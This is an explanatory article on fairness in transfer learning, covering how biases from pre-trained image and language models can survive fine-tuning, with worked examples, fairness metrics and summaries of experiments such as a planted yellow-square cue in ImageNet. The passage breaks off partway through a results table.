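# Fairness in transfer learning and why adapting a pre-trained model may not remove its biases

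## Pre-trained models, adaptation and the meaning of bias

Transfer learning means training a machine-learning model on a large, general dataset and then adapting it to a narrower task, usually with much less data. Most image classifiers, text classifiers and medical screening tools are now built this way. Researchers working on fairness in transfer learning study how the adapted model treats different groups of people and how much of that treatment comes from the earlier training.

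Suppose a developer at a clinic has 2,000 photographs of skin lesions and wants a model that flags the ones a specialist should see. Half the photographs show darker skin and half show lighter skin, and dangerous lesions are equally common in both halves. The developer has also checked the photographs for clues other than the lesion itself, such as a ruler that doctors place only beside lesions they already suspect. Because 2,000 photographs are too few to train an accurate model from scratch, the developer downloads a pre-trained model, which a large company has trained on many millions of images, and adapts it to the clinic's photographs. The developer assumes that the adapted model is fair because the clinic's dataset is fair.

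That assumption can fail. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) start with a researcher in a similar position who has pictures of animals instead of lesions. They define bias transfer as the persistence of a pre-trained model's bias after the model is adapted to a new task, called the target task. Biases can survive adaptation, sometimes even when the target data don't support them. How often this happens depends a good deal on which parts of the model the developer allows to change and on how bias is defined.

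Developers adapt downloaded models on a very large scale. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, and traced which were adapted from which. One IBM language model, Granite 3.1, had 146 descendants over five generations. A derived model's description is on average about half as long as its parent's. A developer worried about bias cannot always check the original training data either. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found that models with disclosed and available training data accounted for 79.3% of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 and about 39% in 2025.

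### What adaptation changes

A neural network passes an input through a series of layers, each of which combines the numbers it receives according to adjustable weights. Just before the last layer, the input has become a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, its features. The last layer, the final classifier, weighs the features and adds them up:

score = w · φ(x) + b

Here x is the input, φ(x) is its features, and w and b are the weights of the final classifier. The model flags the photograph if the score passes a threshold.

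Pre-training sets all of these weights at once, on a task such as sorting everyday photographs into a thousand categories. The clinic does not need those categories, so the developer replaces the old final classifier with a new one that has two outcomes, dangerous or harmless, and keeps everything that produces φ(x). An adapted image model therefore starts with the pre-trained model's way of describing pictures, and adaptation methods differ in how much of it the developer can change.

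Fixed-feature transfer leaves the pre-trained features unchanged. The developer freezes every layer except the last and trains only that layer's weights, w, and bias, b. With 2,048 features and a yes-or-no decision, that comes to 2,049 numbers. Training takes little compute and works with little data, but two photographs with identical features will get identical scores, whatever the target data contain.

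In full fine-tuning every weight may change. The weights start at their pre-trained values and training moves them step by step toward values that fit the target data. For a large model this is expensive. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, take the example of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, where each new task would require storing another 175 billion. There are halfway options, such as training only the last two layers, or only the additive constants in each layer. (Engineers call those constants "biases", which has nothing to do with fairness.)

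Hu and colleagues proposed low-rank adaptation, a now very common method that trains far fewer parameters. It freezes a weight matrix W₀ in the network and adds a correction, so that the layer computes with W₀ + BA, where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A a short, wide one. Training changes only A and B. In GPT-3, W₀ can measure 12,288 by 12,288, about 151 million entries. If the narrow side of A and B is 2, together they have 49,152 entries. B starts at zero, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the pre-trained one, and only the correction can make it differ.

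Low-rank adaptation changes a model's features even though the original weights in W₀ stay fixed, because it changes the layer's output and every later computation that depends on it. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (2025), a review of the method, counts the preservation of the pre-trained weights as an advantage because it protects the model from losing earlier abilities while it learns new ones. It might also preserve earlier biases.

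Prompting leaves a language model's weights and output layer unchanged. The developer writes an instruction, perhaps with a handful of solved examples, and the model responds to it. Prefix tuning, a related method, also freezes the model but trains a few extra vectors that are placed before the user's text. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists in-context learning (prompting with examples), supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as the usual ways to adapt today's large general models. Reinforcement learning rewards good outputs instead of supplying correct ones. Unlike prompting, it changes the model's weights, either by updating all of them or by training only a low-rank correction.

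### Three meanings of bias

People use "bias" to mean at least three different faults, and a dataset can be free of one but full of another.

A spurious correlation is a link between an irrelevant attribute and the label that holds in the training data but not in general. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, give an example from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The task is to tell blond hair from dark hair. Of the 162,770 training pictures, only 1,387 show blond men. The rule that men have dark hair therefore seldom fails on the training data, and a model that adopts it can score well on average while misclassifying blond men.

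Under-representation means that a dataset has too few examples of a group, whether or not group and label are linked. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) examined two standard collections of face photographs and found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other. A model that learns from such a collection is trained on few darker-skinned faces, and a test on the same collection gives those faces little weight in the average.

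A stereotyped association is a link between a social group and a trait or role that a model learns without being trained for a particular task. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan traced such links to ordinary web text, which contains human prejudices that any statistical model can learn. Yang and colleagues describe a simple case in translation. A system translating "the engineer solved the problem" into German may default to the masculine *der Ingenieur*, which was 75 times as common as the feminine *die Ingenieurin* in one English–German corpus.

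These overlap, since female engineers are also under-represented in that corpus. In practice, they differ in how an investigator would find them. A correlation is spurious only relative to some label, so there is none to find until someone has chosen the task. An investigator can look for a stereotyped association in the pre-trained model itself, before any target task exists, and bias measured there is called intrinsic bias. Task bias is a difference between groups in the adapted model's behaviour on the target task.

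This distinction also shows that the word "balanced" is ambiguous, which is why Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, treat spurious correlation and under-representation separately. They define an attribute's correlation level as the percentage of images with that attribute that show women. In a dataset of 500 women and 500 men, where 80 women and 20 men wear earrings, the groups are equal in size but the correlation level is 80%, so a model could learn to guess earrings from gender. In a dataset of 10 women and 990 men, where one in ten of each group wears earrings, gender does not predict earrings, but the model sees only one woman wearing them. The developer at the clinic has ruled out both problems in the target data, but not in the millions of images used for pre-training.

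### Measures of fairness

The usual measures of task bias compare the model's decisions with the truth, group by group. Here, Y = 1 means that a lesion is dangerous, Ŷ = 1 means that the model flags it, and A is the patient's group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) sets out most of the definitions in current use.

- The true-positive rate is the share of dangerous lesions that the model flags, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A). The true-positive-rate gap is the difference in this rate between two groups.
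- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless lesions that the model flags by mistake, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A), and the false-positive-rate gap is again the difference between groups.
- Demographic parity requires the model to flag the same share of each group, P(Ŷ = 1 | A), whatever the truth.
- Equalized odds requires both gaps to be zero.
- Worst-group accuracy is the share of correct decisions in the group where that share is lowest.

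Equalized odds requires both equal true-positive rates and equal false-positive rates across groups. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) calls the first condition alone "equal opportunity" and the second alone "predictive equality". Which condition matters depends on who is harmed by a mistake. If a model picks employees to dismiss, the false positives are good workers who lose their jobs, and equal opportunity does not require the rate of these errors to be equal across groups.

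Here are invented results for the clinic's model on 200 new patients, one lesion each.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, flagged | 18 | 12 | |
| Dangerous, missed | 2 | 8 | |
| Harmless, flagged | 2 | 8 | |
| Harmless, cleared | 78 | 72 | |
| Share flagged | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
| True-positive rate | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| False-positive rate | 2.5% | 10% | 7.5 points |
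| Accuracy | 96% | 84% | 12 points |

The model meets demographic parity exactly, since it flags 20 of the 100 patients in each group, but it falls far short of equalized odds. In group B it misses 8 of the 20 dangerous lesions and flags 8 harmless ones instead. Hardt and colleagues objected that demographic parity allows a model to pick the right people in one group and the wrong people in the other, as long as the percentages match.

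Worst-group accuracy depends on how groups are defined. With two groups of patients, A and B, it is 84% here. Sagawa and colleagues instead form a group from each combination of attribute and label, which gives four: dangerous lesions in A (90% accuracy), harmless lesions in A (97.5%), dangerous lesions in B (60%) and harmless lesions in B (90%). Worst-group accuracy is then 60%. The model's overall accuracy is 90%. Readers need to know which definition a paper uses to interpret its worst-group accuracy.

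A model can also meet equalized odds but miss demographic parity. Suppose dangerous lesions are twice as common in group B, 40 in 100 against 20 in 100, and a different model has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10% in both groups, so it meets equalized odds. It flags 18 + 8 = 26 patients in group A and 36 + 6 = 42 in group B, missing demographic parity by 16 percentage points. Even a perfect model would miss it by 20 points. When the true rates differ, a model must misclassify some patients to meet demographic parity, which is Hardt and colleagues' other main objection to it.

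In the second example, a flag is also less reliable for group A than for group B. Of the flagged patients in group A, 18 out of 26 (69%) have a dangerous lesion, compared with 36 out of 42 (86%) in group B. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, restates the well-known theorem that if the true rates differ between groups, then outside a few special cases no model can satisfy equalized odds and also make its predictions equally reliable for each group. Someone therefore has to choose between equalized odds and equally reliable predictions.

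Gaps also have a weakness as a measure, because a model can close them by getting worse. If the model in the table treated group A as badly as group B, missing 8 dangerous lesions and flagging 8 harmless ones, every gap would be zero, but no patient in group B would be better off. Worst-group accuracy, on the four-group definition, would stay at 60%, which is a good reason to report it next to the gaps.

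Small samples are also a problem. The 30-point gap in the table is based on 20 dangerous lesions per group, and a rough 95% interval runs from about 5 to 55 points. Ferrara argues that auditors should run statistical tests instead of comparing a single figure with a fixed threshold. That seems especially right for transfer learning, because developers turn to a pre-trained model when they have little data.

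Text written by a model may have no true label, so Yang and colleagues score each output, for example for toxicity, and check whether the average score is the same for prompts about each group. If the score is 1 for "flagged" and 0 for "not flagged", this test reduces to demographic parity, so it also doesn't measure whether the outcomes were deserved.

All the measures in the table depend only on the decisions, the true labels and the group labels (which group each patient belongs to). Hardt and colleagues call such measures "oblivious" because they don't take into account how the model reached its decisions. The table would be the same whether the clinic's photographs or the images the company used years earlier caused the model to miss the 8 lesions in group B.

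## Why training on clean data can leave an old bias in place

If the clinic's model inherited its errors in group B from pre-training, training on clean photographs may not correct them, because it can leave some weights unchanged. When a simple linear model makes an error, training adjusts each weight in proportion to its input, so a weight whose input is zero in every target example keeps its pre-trained value.

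### The span argument

Salman and colleagues make the point with a linear classifier, score = w · x, that has learned its weights from a large source dataset and now has to fit a small target dataset. Gradient descent changes w in small steps, each of which moves against the gradient of the loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are. For one target example x with label y (0 or 1), the gradient of the logistic loss is

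(σ(w · x) − y) x

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a score into a probability. The bracket is a single number, the prediction error. Each step therefore adds some multiple of a target example to w, and after any number of steps

w_final = w_start + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ

The span of the examples is the set of all such weighted sums. If a direction u is at right angles to every target example, then u · xᵢ = 0 for each of them, and u · w_final = u · w_start. So if the source model's output depended strongly on u, the adapted model's output depends on it exactly as strongly.

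Salman and colleagues specify squared loss for the adaptation step but give the gradient for logistic loss. The argument holds for both because each gradient is an error times the example. For the squared loss ½(w · x − y)², the gradient is (w · x − y) x.

They also assume that there are fewer target examples than inputs per example, so some directions must lie outside the examples' span. If 2,048 numbers describe each of the clinic's 2,000 photographs, at least 48 independent directions lie outside the span. More data may not help, because if an input is zero in every example, its direction stays outside the span even with a million examples.

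Suppose a logistic model has only two inputs: a task signal s, such as how irregular a lesion's border is, and a group marker m, which is 1 for members of one group and 0 otherwise. Pre-training has left their weights at 1 and 2. If m is 0 throughout the target data, every gradient has the form error × (s, 0), so the first weight moves to fit the data and the second stays at 2. A person with s = 0 and no marker gets a score of 0, which is a 50% prediction. An otherwise identical person with the marker gets a score of 2, which is a prediction of about 88%. Testing on held-out target data will not reveal the problem, because the marker never appears there.

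Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, proved that gradient descent on a logistic regression model converges to weights with two parts, provided the loss has a minimum and the learning rate is suitable. The part within the span of the target data depends only on that data, and the part outside the span is unchanged from the starting weights. With enough training, pre-training therefore has no effect on how the model treats inputs within the span, but it still affects how the model treats inputs outside it.

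The component left over from pre-training is also why people use pre-trained models. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned image models and tested them on two kinds of altered data. When the test images contained something new, such as a tint absent from the target data, pre-trained models did substantially better than models trained from scratch. When the test only reversed or removed a correlation already present in the target data, pre-training gave almost no advantage. A developer can't simply discard the leftover weights to remove the bias, because they include the useful ones too.

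### Silent data and contradicting data

Target data provide no evidence about a bias if the cue behind it never varies, but they provide evidence against the bias if the cue varies and is unrelated to the label. People might describe both kinds of dataset as clean, but training on them has very different effects.

To see what contradiction does, let a share p of the target examples carry the marker, uncorrelated with signal and label. Code the labels as −1 and +1, equally common, and let s average zero. Under squared loss the gradient for the marker's weight, w_m, is the average of

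m (w_s s + w_m m − y)

The first and last terms average to zero. The middle one averages to p × w_m, because m² is 1 for a share p of the examples and 0 for the rest. Each step with learning rate η therefore multiplies the weight by (1 − ηp), and after t steps a fraction (1 − ηp)^t remains. With η = 0.1:

| Target examples with the marker | Weight left after 100 steps | After 1,000 steps | After 10,000 steps |
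|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 50% | 0.6% | almost nothing | almost nothing |

At p = 0.01, which would be 20 of the clinic's 2,000 photographs, 37% of the old weight remains after 1,000 steps because so few examples contradict the bias that training hasn't finished removing it. At p = 0.5, almost none remains after the same number of steps. Salman and colleagues saw a similar difference with full fine-tuning. A planted cue kept some influence when the target images lacked it, but not when they scattered the cue at random across the classes.

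Deleting every example that contains a misleading feature, a common way of cleaning data, may therefore leave the bias in place. Suppose the pre-trained model already treats a ruler in the picture as a sign of danger. If the clinic's developer deletes every photograph with a ruler, the target data contain no evidence against that link, and the old weight survives. Keeping rulers in equal proportions of the photographs of dangerous and harmless lesions would provide that evidence. The clinic's data do provide evidence against a direct link between skin tone and danger, because both skin tones appear in the data and dangerous lesions are equally common in each.

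Data from only one group also can't determine how much weight the marker should have, even when every example carries it. Most classifiers have an intercept, a constant added to every score, and if m is always 1, the marker's weight and the intercept receive identical updates. Suppose they start at 2 and 0 and must sum to 0 to fit the target data. Each falls by 1, which leaves a marker weight of 1 and an intercept of −1. Members of the group now get the right predictions, but the predicted probability for a person outside it with s = 0 drops to 27%. Half of the original gap in scores remains, and the error now affects people who are missing from the target data.

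Target data can also support the old bias. A chest X-ray model in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) relied on annotation text in the corner of the image. After full fine-tuning, it still relied on the text in 121 of 123 X-rays where it had done so before. The text correlated with each institution's disease rate in the training data, so the gradient did not push the model away from using it.

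### Weight decay, penalties and early stopping

The span argument assumes that only the prediction loss changes the weights. Developers usually add weight decay, which also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, write it as a penalty, (λ/2)‖w‖² in the notation used here. Weight decay acts on silent directions too, so the marker's weight shrinks as (1 − ηλ)^t even if no target example carries the marker. This is the earlier formula with λ in place of p, so a decay coefficient of 0.01 shrinks a silent bias as fast as contradicting examples would if they made up 1% of the data.

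In practice the weight decay coefficient is often much too small for this to matter. In one experiment, Salman and colleagues adapted a model to a few hundred pictures each of cats and dogs for about 100 steps, with a learning rate of 0.005 and a coefficient of 0.00005. They also used momentum, which carries part of each step into the next and here makes the effective steps about ten times larger. Even so, decay would shrink a weight by less than 0.03% if nothing else changed it. For a model that judged age from faces, they used a far larger coefficient, 0.01, over about 200 steps. Decay could have removed up to 63% of such a weight if the learning rate had stayed at its peak of 0.05, but the rate fell, so it removed less. The bias survived in both experiments.

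*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) puts the usual weight decay coefficients for language models at around 0.05 and reports that changing them had only a minimal, noisy effect on the loss. A developer who tunes for accuracy therefore has little reason to raise them. At a coefficient of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.00002, a weight that the target data don't affect would take about 500,000 steps to fall to 37% of its starting value. Much stronger decay would work faster, but it would also erase the useful weights among those that the target data don't affect.

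Li and colleagues recommend a penalty called L²-SP, (λ/2)‖w − w_start‖², which pulls the weights back towards the pre-trained model. In their image experiments, penalties of this type gave better accuracy than ordinary weight decay. If the new data are silent about a marker, the penalty changes nothing, since the marker's weight is already at its starting value. If the new data contradict the marker, the penalty can make the bias permanent. The pull from the data and the pull from the penalty balance when p w_m = λ(2 − w_m), so the weight settles at 2λ/(p + λ). With p and λ both at 0.01, the weight settles at 1, half its original value, and further training will not lower it. With p = 0.5 and the same λ, it settles at about 0.04.

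Low-rank adaptation reverses the usual effect of weight decay. It trains only a correction to the pre-trained weights, so shrinking the trained numbers towards zero brings the model closer to its pre-trained state. Tian, Huang and Kira (2024), in *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, use this deliberately to keep fine-tuned models near their starting point. With this method, a developer who increases weight decay to remove an old bias would instead help preserve it.

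Early stopping also helps preserve the old weights. Developers often stop training when accuracy on held-out target data stops improving, and Li and colleagues describe this as an implicit bias towards the initial solution. Suppose s² averages 1 in the example with two inputs. The error in the signal's weight then shrinks as (1 − η)^t, so only 0.5% of it remains after 50 steps at η = 0.1. If 1% of examples carry the marker, 95% of the marker's old weight still remains after those 50 steps. The held-out data contain few marked people, so accuracy will have nearly levelled off and the developer will probably stop. The stopping time makes no difference to a silent bias.

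The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps, also affects how much of an old bias remains. Adam, a common optimiser, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. An input that is always zero still has no gradient, so its weight doesn't change. But Adam can change combinations of weights that plain gradient descent would leave unchanged. If every target example is a multiple of (2, 1), plain gradient descent can only move the weights along (2, 1), whereas Adam's first step goes along (1, 1), which is partly outside the span of the examples. Adam can also shrink the weight of a rare marker faster than (1 − ηp)^t, because it enlarges steps for weights with small gradients.

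### Networks with more than one layer

The developer at the clinic throws away the old final classifier, so any inherited bias must come from the earlier layers. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) is an early analysis of how fine-tuning changes those layers, though it concerns accuracy on unfamiliar data rather than fairness. Its model has two linear layers, score = v · (Bx), where B computes the features and v is the final classifier. Every gradient step on B is built from the target examples, so the features change for directions inside the span of those examples and stay fixed outside it. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. Training also changes v to suit the altered features, but the model applies the same v to the unaltered ones.

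With two inputs and a single feature, the score is v(b_s s + b_m m). Start at v = 1, b_s = 1 and b_m = 2, which gives the weights (1, 2) from before, and suppose the target data lack the marker but require a weight of 4 on the signal. In fixed-feature transfer, v has to rise to 4, so the marker's total weight becomes 4 × 2 = 8. In full fine-tuning with small steps, v and b_s both grow to 2, so the marker's total weight becomes 2 × 2 = 4. The marker's influence has quadrupled in the first case and doubled in the second, although b_m stayed at 2 in both. If the data had required a signal weight between 0 and 1, the marker's influence would have shrunk. With a second layer, the old bias is therefore no longer guaranteed to stay the same size, but there is still no reason to expect it to vanish.

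Kumar and colleagues tested the theory on ten pairs of datasets, for instance adapting a model to drawings and testing it on photographs. Full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy on familiar data and 59.3% on unfamiliar data. Fixed-feature transfer averaged 82.9% and 66.2%. Stopping early did not close the gap, even when they used the unfamiliar test data to choose the stopping point. Training the final classifier first and then fine-tuning the whole model did best, at 85.7% and 68.9%, which they attribute to smaller changes to the features. This remedy depends on the old features being good. In the example with one feature, the first stage already fits the target data, so the second changes nothing and the marker keeps its weight of 8.

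Their own measurements also show that the linear analysis only loosely describes a real network. On a task with 17 animal categories, fine-tuning moved the features of the kinds of animal in the fine-tuning data by an average distance of 0.0188, and those of other kinds by 0.0167. The difference is in the predicted direction, but the features of the other kinds moved almost as far. Brown bears, for example, were not in the fine-tuning data, but they share most of their visual directions with the black bears that were.

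A later theoretical paper, *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026), studied small nonlinear networks and found that training the final classifier first distorted the old features about as much as ordinary full fine-tuning did. Training the classifier first may therefore preserve old features, whether helpful or harmful, less reliably than Kumar and colleagues thought.

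Data that contradict an old bias do not always fully remove it either. Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, analysed a model in which each input's weight is the product of two trainable numbers and only a few inputs matter for the target task. Pre-training may have given weight to some irrelevant inputs, which they call inherited false positives. When several sets of weights fit the target data equally well, training in this model favours some over others, as if each weight carried a penalty. The penalty for a weight on a new input is its absolute size. The penalty for an inherited weight w is zero if it keeps its old sign and 2|w| if it flips. The marker's weight of 2 therefore has the same penalty as a weight of 0, and only the data push it down.

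Declèves and colleagues prove that fine-tuning still removes every false positive when there is enough noiseless data. With noisy labels and early stopping, their guarantee rules out new false positives but not inherited ones, and they note that a larger sample would not in general fix this. They do not prove that inherited false positives will remain. In the same setting, a weighted version of the Lasso, which explicitly penalizes inherited weights as well, does remove inherited false positives. The theory assumes that the inputs are independent of one another, which real image features are not.

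How much pre-training matters also depends on choices that seem unrelated to bias. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) studied a similar model in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*. They found that the size of the initial random weights determines how strongly the fine-tuned solution depends on the pre-trained one, and that at some settings this dependence disappears. Most of these sizes are fixed before pre-training begins, so a developer who downloads the model can't change them, but can choose the scale of the new final classifier. In their theory, a very large scale makes the result independent of pre-training, but also removes the benefits of pre-training. Their experiments with real image networks measured accuracy on new tasks, so the effect of these settings on the use of an unwanted marker is still unknown.

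The best evidence so far for transformers, the networks behind today's language models, comes from *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained small transformers on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The deleted rules' share of the output soon fell from about 50% to near zero. But when the deleted rules appeared in a prompt, the models kept interpreting them correctly for orders of magnitude more fine-tuning steps.

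The difference between data that contradict what a model has learned and data that contain no evidence about it explains much of this. The training texts contradict the deleted rules as outputs, because every text shows the model that something else comes next. But the rules never occur as inputs, so the texts contain no evidence about how to read them. Luo and colleagues conclude that the average gradient neither damages nor protects the old representations, and that random variation between batches of examples slowly wears them away.

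They tested this by changing the learning rate, η. Each Adam step moves a weight by roughly η, so a steady push moves it by about ηt in t steps, while random pushes partly cancel and move it by about η√t. Cutting the learning rate to a third should therefore make the behaviour take 3 times as long to suppress and the representation 9 times as long to lose. Their results at three learning rates fit that pattern. With weight decay of strength λ, the representation was lost sooner when 1/(ηλ), the number of steps decay needs to act, was shorter than the time noise would have taken. A pull towards the pre-trained weights delayed or prevented the loss of the representation.

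In a real transformer, unlike in the linear model, noise probably erodes a silent bias eventually, but a typical fine-tuning run may end long before that happens. The gap between the two timescales varies. When Luo and colleagues trained a model on English and French and then fine-tuned it on English alone, it stopped writing French well before 100 steps, and its representation of French began to degrade soon after that point. If they brought French back into the training data before then, the model recovered it immediately.

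## Image classifiers before and after fine-tuning

Nobody has a full list of the biases in a real pre-trained model, so it is hard to tell which of them survive adaptation. Salman and colleagues therefore planted a known bias. They started with ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, and added a small yellow square to some of the pictures in its 118 dog categories without changing the labels. A model trained on these pictures can learn that a yellow square means a dog. The target datasets contain no such squares, so the researchers could add one to a test image and see whether it still affected the adapted model's predictions.

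### The yellow square

They measured the reaction with the attack success rate. It comes from research on backdoor attacks, in which someone tampers with training data so that a hidden trigger changes a model's output:

success rate = P(C(T(x)) ≠ y | C(x) = y)

Here C(x) is the model's answer for image x, y is the right answer, and T(x) is the same image with the square added. If a model gets 80 of 100 test images right and the square turns 20 of those 80 answers wrong, the rate is 25%. A model with no planted bias can also score above zero, since the square may cover part of the object or look odd. Salman and colleagues therefore repeated each test with a model pre-trained on unmodified ImageNet images. The difference between the two rates is the part due to the planted bias.

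The model pre-trained on the tampered pictures had the higher rate across a range of target datasets with fixed-feature transfer. Its rate was still higher with full fine-tuning, but the difference was smaller.

The researchers also varied how many dog pictures had the square. Adding it to more pictures made the pre-trained model more sensitive to it. But a small share of tampered pictures was enough for the bias to survive adaptation, and a larger share did not reliably make the adapted model more biased, so a developer can't assume that a rare flaw in the pre-training data will have a small effect later. Perhaps even a few squares are enough for the network to build features that respond to them, and the new final classifier then weighs those features without regard to how strongly the old one did.

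Next they tried to remove the bias through the target data, by placing the square at random across all the target classes so that it didn't predict any of them. Full fine-tuning on these pictures corrected the bias, but fixed-feature transfer did not fully remove it, because the developer can only reweigh features that already respond to the square.

These experiments used ResNet-18, an 18-layer network design from 2015 that is small by current standards. Salman and colleagues repeated the basic test with several other standard designs, adapting each to CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs and ships. The bias survived fixed-feature transfer in all of them, but under full fine-tuning every other design seemed more resistant to the square than ResNet-18. The planted-square result for full fine-tuning therefore comes mostly from the design that showed the bias most strongly.

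### People, faces and tennis balls

Salman and colleagues also tested cues more realistic than yellow squares. In one experiment, they pre-trained a model to tell cats from dogs using pictures from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. In these pictures, the dogs always appeared with people and the cats never did. They then adapted the model to 485 new pictures of cats and 485 of dogs, none of which showed a person. The adapted model was still highly sensitive to people, under both fixed-feature transfer and full fine-tuning.

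A comparison model was also slightly more likely to predict "dog" when a person appeared, even though none of its training pictures, including those used for pre-training, showed people. Salman and colleagues suspect that other objects in those pictures were responsible. This result suggests that not all of an adapted model's reaction to a cue is inherited.

The next experiment is closer to the usual concerns about fairness. The task was to tell old faces from young ones in CelebA. One pre-training set had 4,000 old men and 4,000 young women, but only 1,000 old women and 1,000 young men. A comparison set had 2,500 of each. After pre-training on the skewed set, a model tended to call men old and women young. The researchers adapted both models to three sets of 10,000 new faces, each half old and half young:

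| Target set | Young men | Young women | Old men | Old women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women only | 0 | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| 20% men | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| 50% men | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

On all three target sets, and with both ways of adapting, the model pre-trained on the skewed set was more sensitive to gender than the one pre-trained on the balanced set. This is unsurprising for the set with only women, which contains no evidence about men. In the other two sets, however, gender and age are unrelated, which contradicts the link learned in pre-training. (Salman and colleagues describe the mixed target set in their main figure as half men in one place and 20% men in another, but they report the same conclusion for both.) Full fine-tuning on contradicting data did not remove this bias, although it had removed the one tied to the yellow square.

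In both of those experiments, the researchers had exaggerated a bias before testing whether it transferred, but their last experiment used ordinary ImageNet models. They guessed that such a model would associate a round yellow shape with tennis balls and a chain-like pattern with fences, and confirmed this by overlaying each on ImageNet pictures, which shifted the predictions. Then they adapted the model to CIFAR-10, which has no class for either object, and put the same overlays on its 10,000 test pictures. The adapted models' predictions clustered heavily in particular classes, again with both ways of adapting. A model trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 spread its predictions almost evenly over the ten classes, as it should. The chain pattern had a similar effect on models adapted to classify birds, flowers, food and scenes, and the yellow shape on models adapted to classify aircraft, birds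 and scenes. An overlaid hat, which pushed the ImageNet model towards "cowboy hat", also skewed the adapted CIFAR-10 model's predictions.

CIFAR-10 has no tennis ball class, so the adapted model makes a different mistake. The overlay presumably still triggers features that the model learned for tennis balls on ImageNet, and the new final classifier happens to treat those features as evidence for one of its own classes. A developer who knew exactly what was wrong with the pre-trained model would still have trouble predicting which errors that flaw would cause on the new task.

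### Starting from a model trained on gender

These results show that models can inherit bias. Wang and Russakovsky asked when this matters in a more ordinary setting, where the target data are scarce and include both men and women. They pre-trained one model on CelebA to classify faces as male or female, as an extreme case of gendered features, and three control models to recognise hats, bangs (a fringe) and chubby faces. They then fully fine-tuned each model on 1,024 pictures to recognise one of 11 other attributes, such as earrings or bags under the eyes.

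Bias here is the false-positive rate for women minus the rate for men. The gendered model ended up no more biased than the most biased control on seven of the 11 attributes, but more biased on the other four (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eyebags). This is a cautious count, since the gendered model could have been more biased than the average control on more than four attributes.

Two properties of the attributes helped explain the difference. One was how strongly the attribute correlated with gender in the target data, and the other was its salience, meaning how easily a network learns it compared with gender. To measure salience, Wang and Russakovsky trained a model on data in which the attribute and gender coincided exactly, so that, for instance, every man wore glasses and no woman did. They tested the model on equal numbers of all four combinations to see whether its predictions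 matched the glasses or the gender, then repeated the experiment with the pairing reversed. Glasses were very salient, and a slightly open mouth was much less so.

A regression on 22 cases, with each attribute at its natural correlation and again at 80%, found that a biased starting point mattered more when the correlation was high and the attribute was hard to see. The coefficients were 2.19 for correlation (95% interval 0.53 to 3.85) and 1.30 for salience (0.27 to 2.34). Both intervals exclude zero but are so wide that the sizes of the effects are very uncertain. The direction makes sense because training is unlikely to move the model away from using gender if gender is easy to detect and helps to predict the answer.

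The amount of target data also mattered. Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned on sets ranging from 16 pictures to the full set of about 130,000. For earrings, the gendered and control models became about equally biased at around 512 pictures. For eyebags, which are less salient and more strongly correlated with gender, this took around 4,096. The clinic's 2,000 photographs fall between those two numbers, but skin lesions may not behave like either attribute.

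More fine-tuning data did not always reduce the difference in bias between the gendered and control models. In a similar experiment on COCO, the researchers selected pictures in which the objects strongly predicted a person's gender, and the difference grew when they fine-tuned on 10,000 of these pictures instead of 1,000. They attribute this to a correlation so strong that the model continued to benefit from using it. When they instead blurred the objects to make them harder to see, the gendered model was again more biased than the control, but more data narrowed the difference.

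### Changing the target data

Wang and Russakovsky then tried to correct the bias by changing the mix of pictures used for fine-tuning, this time with widely available pre-trained models rather than ones they had deliberately biased. For eyebags, they built a task with equal numbers of men and women in which women made up only 20% of the faces with eyebags. They kept these proportions in the test set and fine-tuned the models on 1,024 pictures, varying the correlation between eyebags and gender.

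They judged accuracy by the AUC, which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen face with eyebags a higher score than one without. An AUC of 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. MoCo, a model pre-trained without labels, had the highest AUC of their five starting points and also the largest gap. Its results were:

| Women's share of eyebags in the target data | AUC, new pictures | Gap, new pictures | AUC, reweighted | Gap, reweighted |
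|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 | 0.89 | −0.45 |
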